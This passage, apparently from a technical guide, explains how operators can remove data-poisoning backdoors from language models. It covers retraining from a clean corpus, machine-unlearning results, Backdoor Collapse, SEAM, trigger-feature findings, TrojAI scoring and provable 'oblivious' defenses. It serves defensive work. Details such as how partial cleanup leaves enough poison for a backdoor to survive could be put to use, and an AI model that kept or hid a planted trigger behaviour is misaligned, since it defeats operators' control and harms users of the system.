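Retraining is expensive and can still fail. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that defenders often identify only part of the poison, and the rest puts the backdoor into the new model. If an intruder added 500 documents and the operator found half, 250 would remain, which was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Returning to the day 9 corpus avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the poisoned documents.

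Operators may want to remove the contamination from a model when no clean version exists. Machine unlearning tries to change a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned records, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method they built on.

Other tests are less encouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods a list containing only poisoned records. *Position* (2026) reports that the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several attacks and model types. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a poisoned model. In *MUBox* (2025), results on a small image classifier varied greatly with the attack, and one method could not preserve accuracy when the number of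 mislabelled examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Some methods do not require the poisoned records. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding known backdoors to a compromised language model makes the unknown backdoor gather near them in the model's internal representation, and that further fine-tuning can then restore harmless answers to all of them. SEAM, developed in the TrojAI programme, trains a model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small clean dataset.

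Cutting out the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not stop the model from responding to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed it.

TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the proportional fall in the attack's success rate by the share of ordinary performance that remained. If removal cut the success rate from 100 to 7 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent, the score would be 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90. Despite that score, an agent that met the trigger repeatedly would probably still carry out the attack at least once. The programme's final report calls complete removal without damage to the model an unsolved problem.

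For some simple tasks, it is possible to prove that a planted fault has been removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, chosen at random. To add 20 and 30, a wrapper picks a random number such as 7 and has the program calculate 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then add the results. It repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. A fault planted for 20 + 30 then has little effect, because the program rarely has to add those two numbers directly.

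The same approach can neutralise a backdoor even if nobody has detected it, provided the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or another suitable pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for writing code or answering questions, so the proof does not help with the language models on most platforms.

For the example platform, the operator should keep B1, F1 and F2 if their digests match, resume training B2 from day 9, and fine-tune F3 to F6 again with data from before the intrusion. Targeted removal is a reasonable stopgap for an application that cannot stay offline during that work, as long as the operator revokes any permission that would let a surviving backdoor do serious harm.
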